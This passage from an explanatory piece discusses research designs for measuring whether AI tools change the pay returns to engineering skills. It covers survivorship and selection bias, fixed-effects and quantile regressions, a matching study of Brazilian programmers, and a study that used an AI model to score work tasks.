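A rising share price can also raise pay without any change in what a skill is worth. If an engineer at an AI company has a salary of $250,000 and shares worth $200,000 a year when granted, tripling the company's value raises the total from $450,000 to $850,000. A colleague with the same salary and shares who maintains the payroll website and has never trained a model gets the same increase.

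Including employees of AI companies among top earners can make it look as if using AI raises pay. Suppose 40 of 100 top earners work at AI companies, where everyone uses the company's own agents daily. Of the other 60, 36 use agents daily, which is 60%, the same rate as among engineers in general. A study of all 100 would find that 76% of top earners use agents daily, but the whole difference comes from people whose employer makes the agents.

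### Designs that can measure a return

The cure for survivorship is to choose the sample before the outcome is known. A researcher could take every engineer employed in 2021, successful or not, and follow them all to 2026, including those who leave software. Measuring each person against their own past also removes whatever was already different about them. Economists often write this as

ln wᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β × (sᵢ × Aₜ) + εᵢₜ

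wᵢₜ is person i's pay in year t. αᵢ stands for everything about the person that doesn't change, and γₜ for whatever happens to everyone that year. sᵢ is the person's skill, measured before AI tools arrived. Aₜ is 0 before the tools arrived and 1 afterwards, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. β is the change in the return to the skill.

For example, suppose a strong designer's pay rises from $150,000 to $180,000 while a weaker designer's rises from $100,000 to $110,000. The strong designer earned 50% more at the start and earns 64% more in the later year, so the return to design skill has risen by about 9% (1.20 / 1.10). The equation leaves out anyone without pay, so the researcher also has to count how many people with each skill lost their jobs.

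Researchers can use quantile regression to find out whether a skill pays more at the top. It uses everyone's data to estimate the skill's return at several points in the pay distribution. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Point in the pay distribution | Without the skill | With the skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth earn less than | $80,000 | $80,000 | 0% |
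| Median | $120,000 | $126,000 | 5% |
| Highest-paid tenth earn more than | $180,000 | $225,000 | 25% |

A study of top earners would miss the 0% result, and an average over everyone would hide the differences among the three results. The 25% result doesn't mean that a well-paid engineer who learned the skill would get a 25% raise, because the best-paid people with the skill may differ in other ways from the best-paid people without it.

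Matching deals with some of those differences. The Chicago Fed's *Analyzing the Impact of Programming Skills on Career Outcomes of Software Engineers* (2025) uses records from Brazil, where companies can register the software they create and name the programmers who wrote it. Programmers with registered software already earned more and had more education than their peers, so comparing the two groups directly would have exaggerated the reward. The researchers therefore paired each of them with someone of the same age, education, pay, occupation and region who had never registered software.

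Before the registration, pay in the two groups didn't differ significantly. Afterwards the programmers' hourly pay was about 6% higher than the other group's, and the gap was similar five years later. The programming language they had used made no detectable difference, although the pay tables imply that it would. Pay rose by nearly 40% for those who wrote data protection software, and by much less for those who wrote programs that generate reports. The gains went mostly to people who had started their careers on high pay. This is better evidence of a widening pay gap at the top than a list of top salaries, though it doesn't concern AI tools.

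But if a manager picked the most promising engineer to build a new product, that engineer might have got the raise anyway, and matching wouldn't account for this. The 6% also combines the value of the skill with the value of public proof of it.

Researchers who study which skills AI makes more valuable also need to classify the skills before they look at pay. Pay for 20 skills that AI doesn't affect might still change over three years, by amounts spread evenly from a 10% fall to a 10% rise. A researcher who sees these results and then labels the five biggest gainers "complementary to AI" will find that complementary skills gained about 8%. Raymond and Dillon's code intensity scores avoid this problem because they come from jobs that began by 2022.

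*Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to score 18,796 work tasks by how far AI could amplify the person doing them, then averaged the scores for each occupation. In a 2024 survey of 105,517 Colombian workers, high-scoring occupations had a larger pay premium in the parts of the economy that seemed to use more AI, but only in formal jobs. In informal jobs, the premium was smaller where AI use seemed higher.

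The model generated the scores in 2026, when its training data could already have included much about which jobs had benefited from AI. The study had no direct data on who used AI, so it estimated adoption from education, firm size, formality and average income. As a result, a sector can count as a heavy user of AI partly because it pays well. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so the scores can't distinguish an engineer who is good at debugging from one who is good at design.

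A study of software engineers could do better by measuring their skills from code, reviews and job descriptions written before 2022, and comparing companies whose contract dates led them to buy AI tools at different times. It would also need each engineer's full pay, including shares, and a record of those who left. GitHub has much of the data on skills and AI adoption, while payroll companies and share registries such as Carta have the data on pay and departures, so the main obstacle is getting private companies to link their records.
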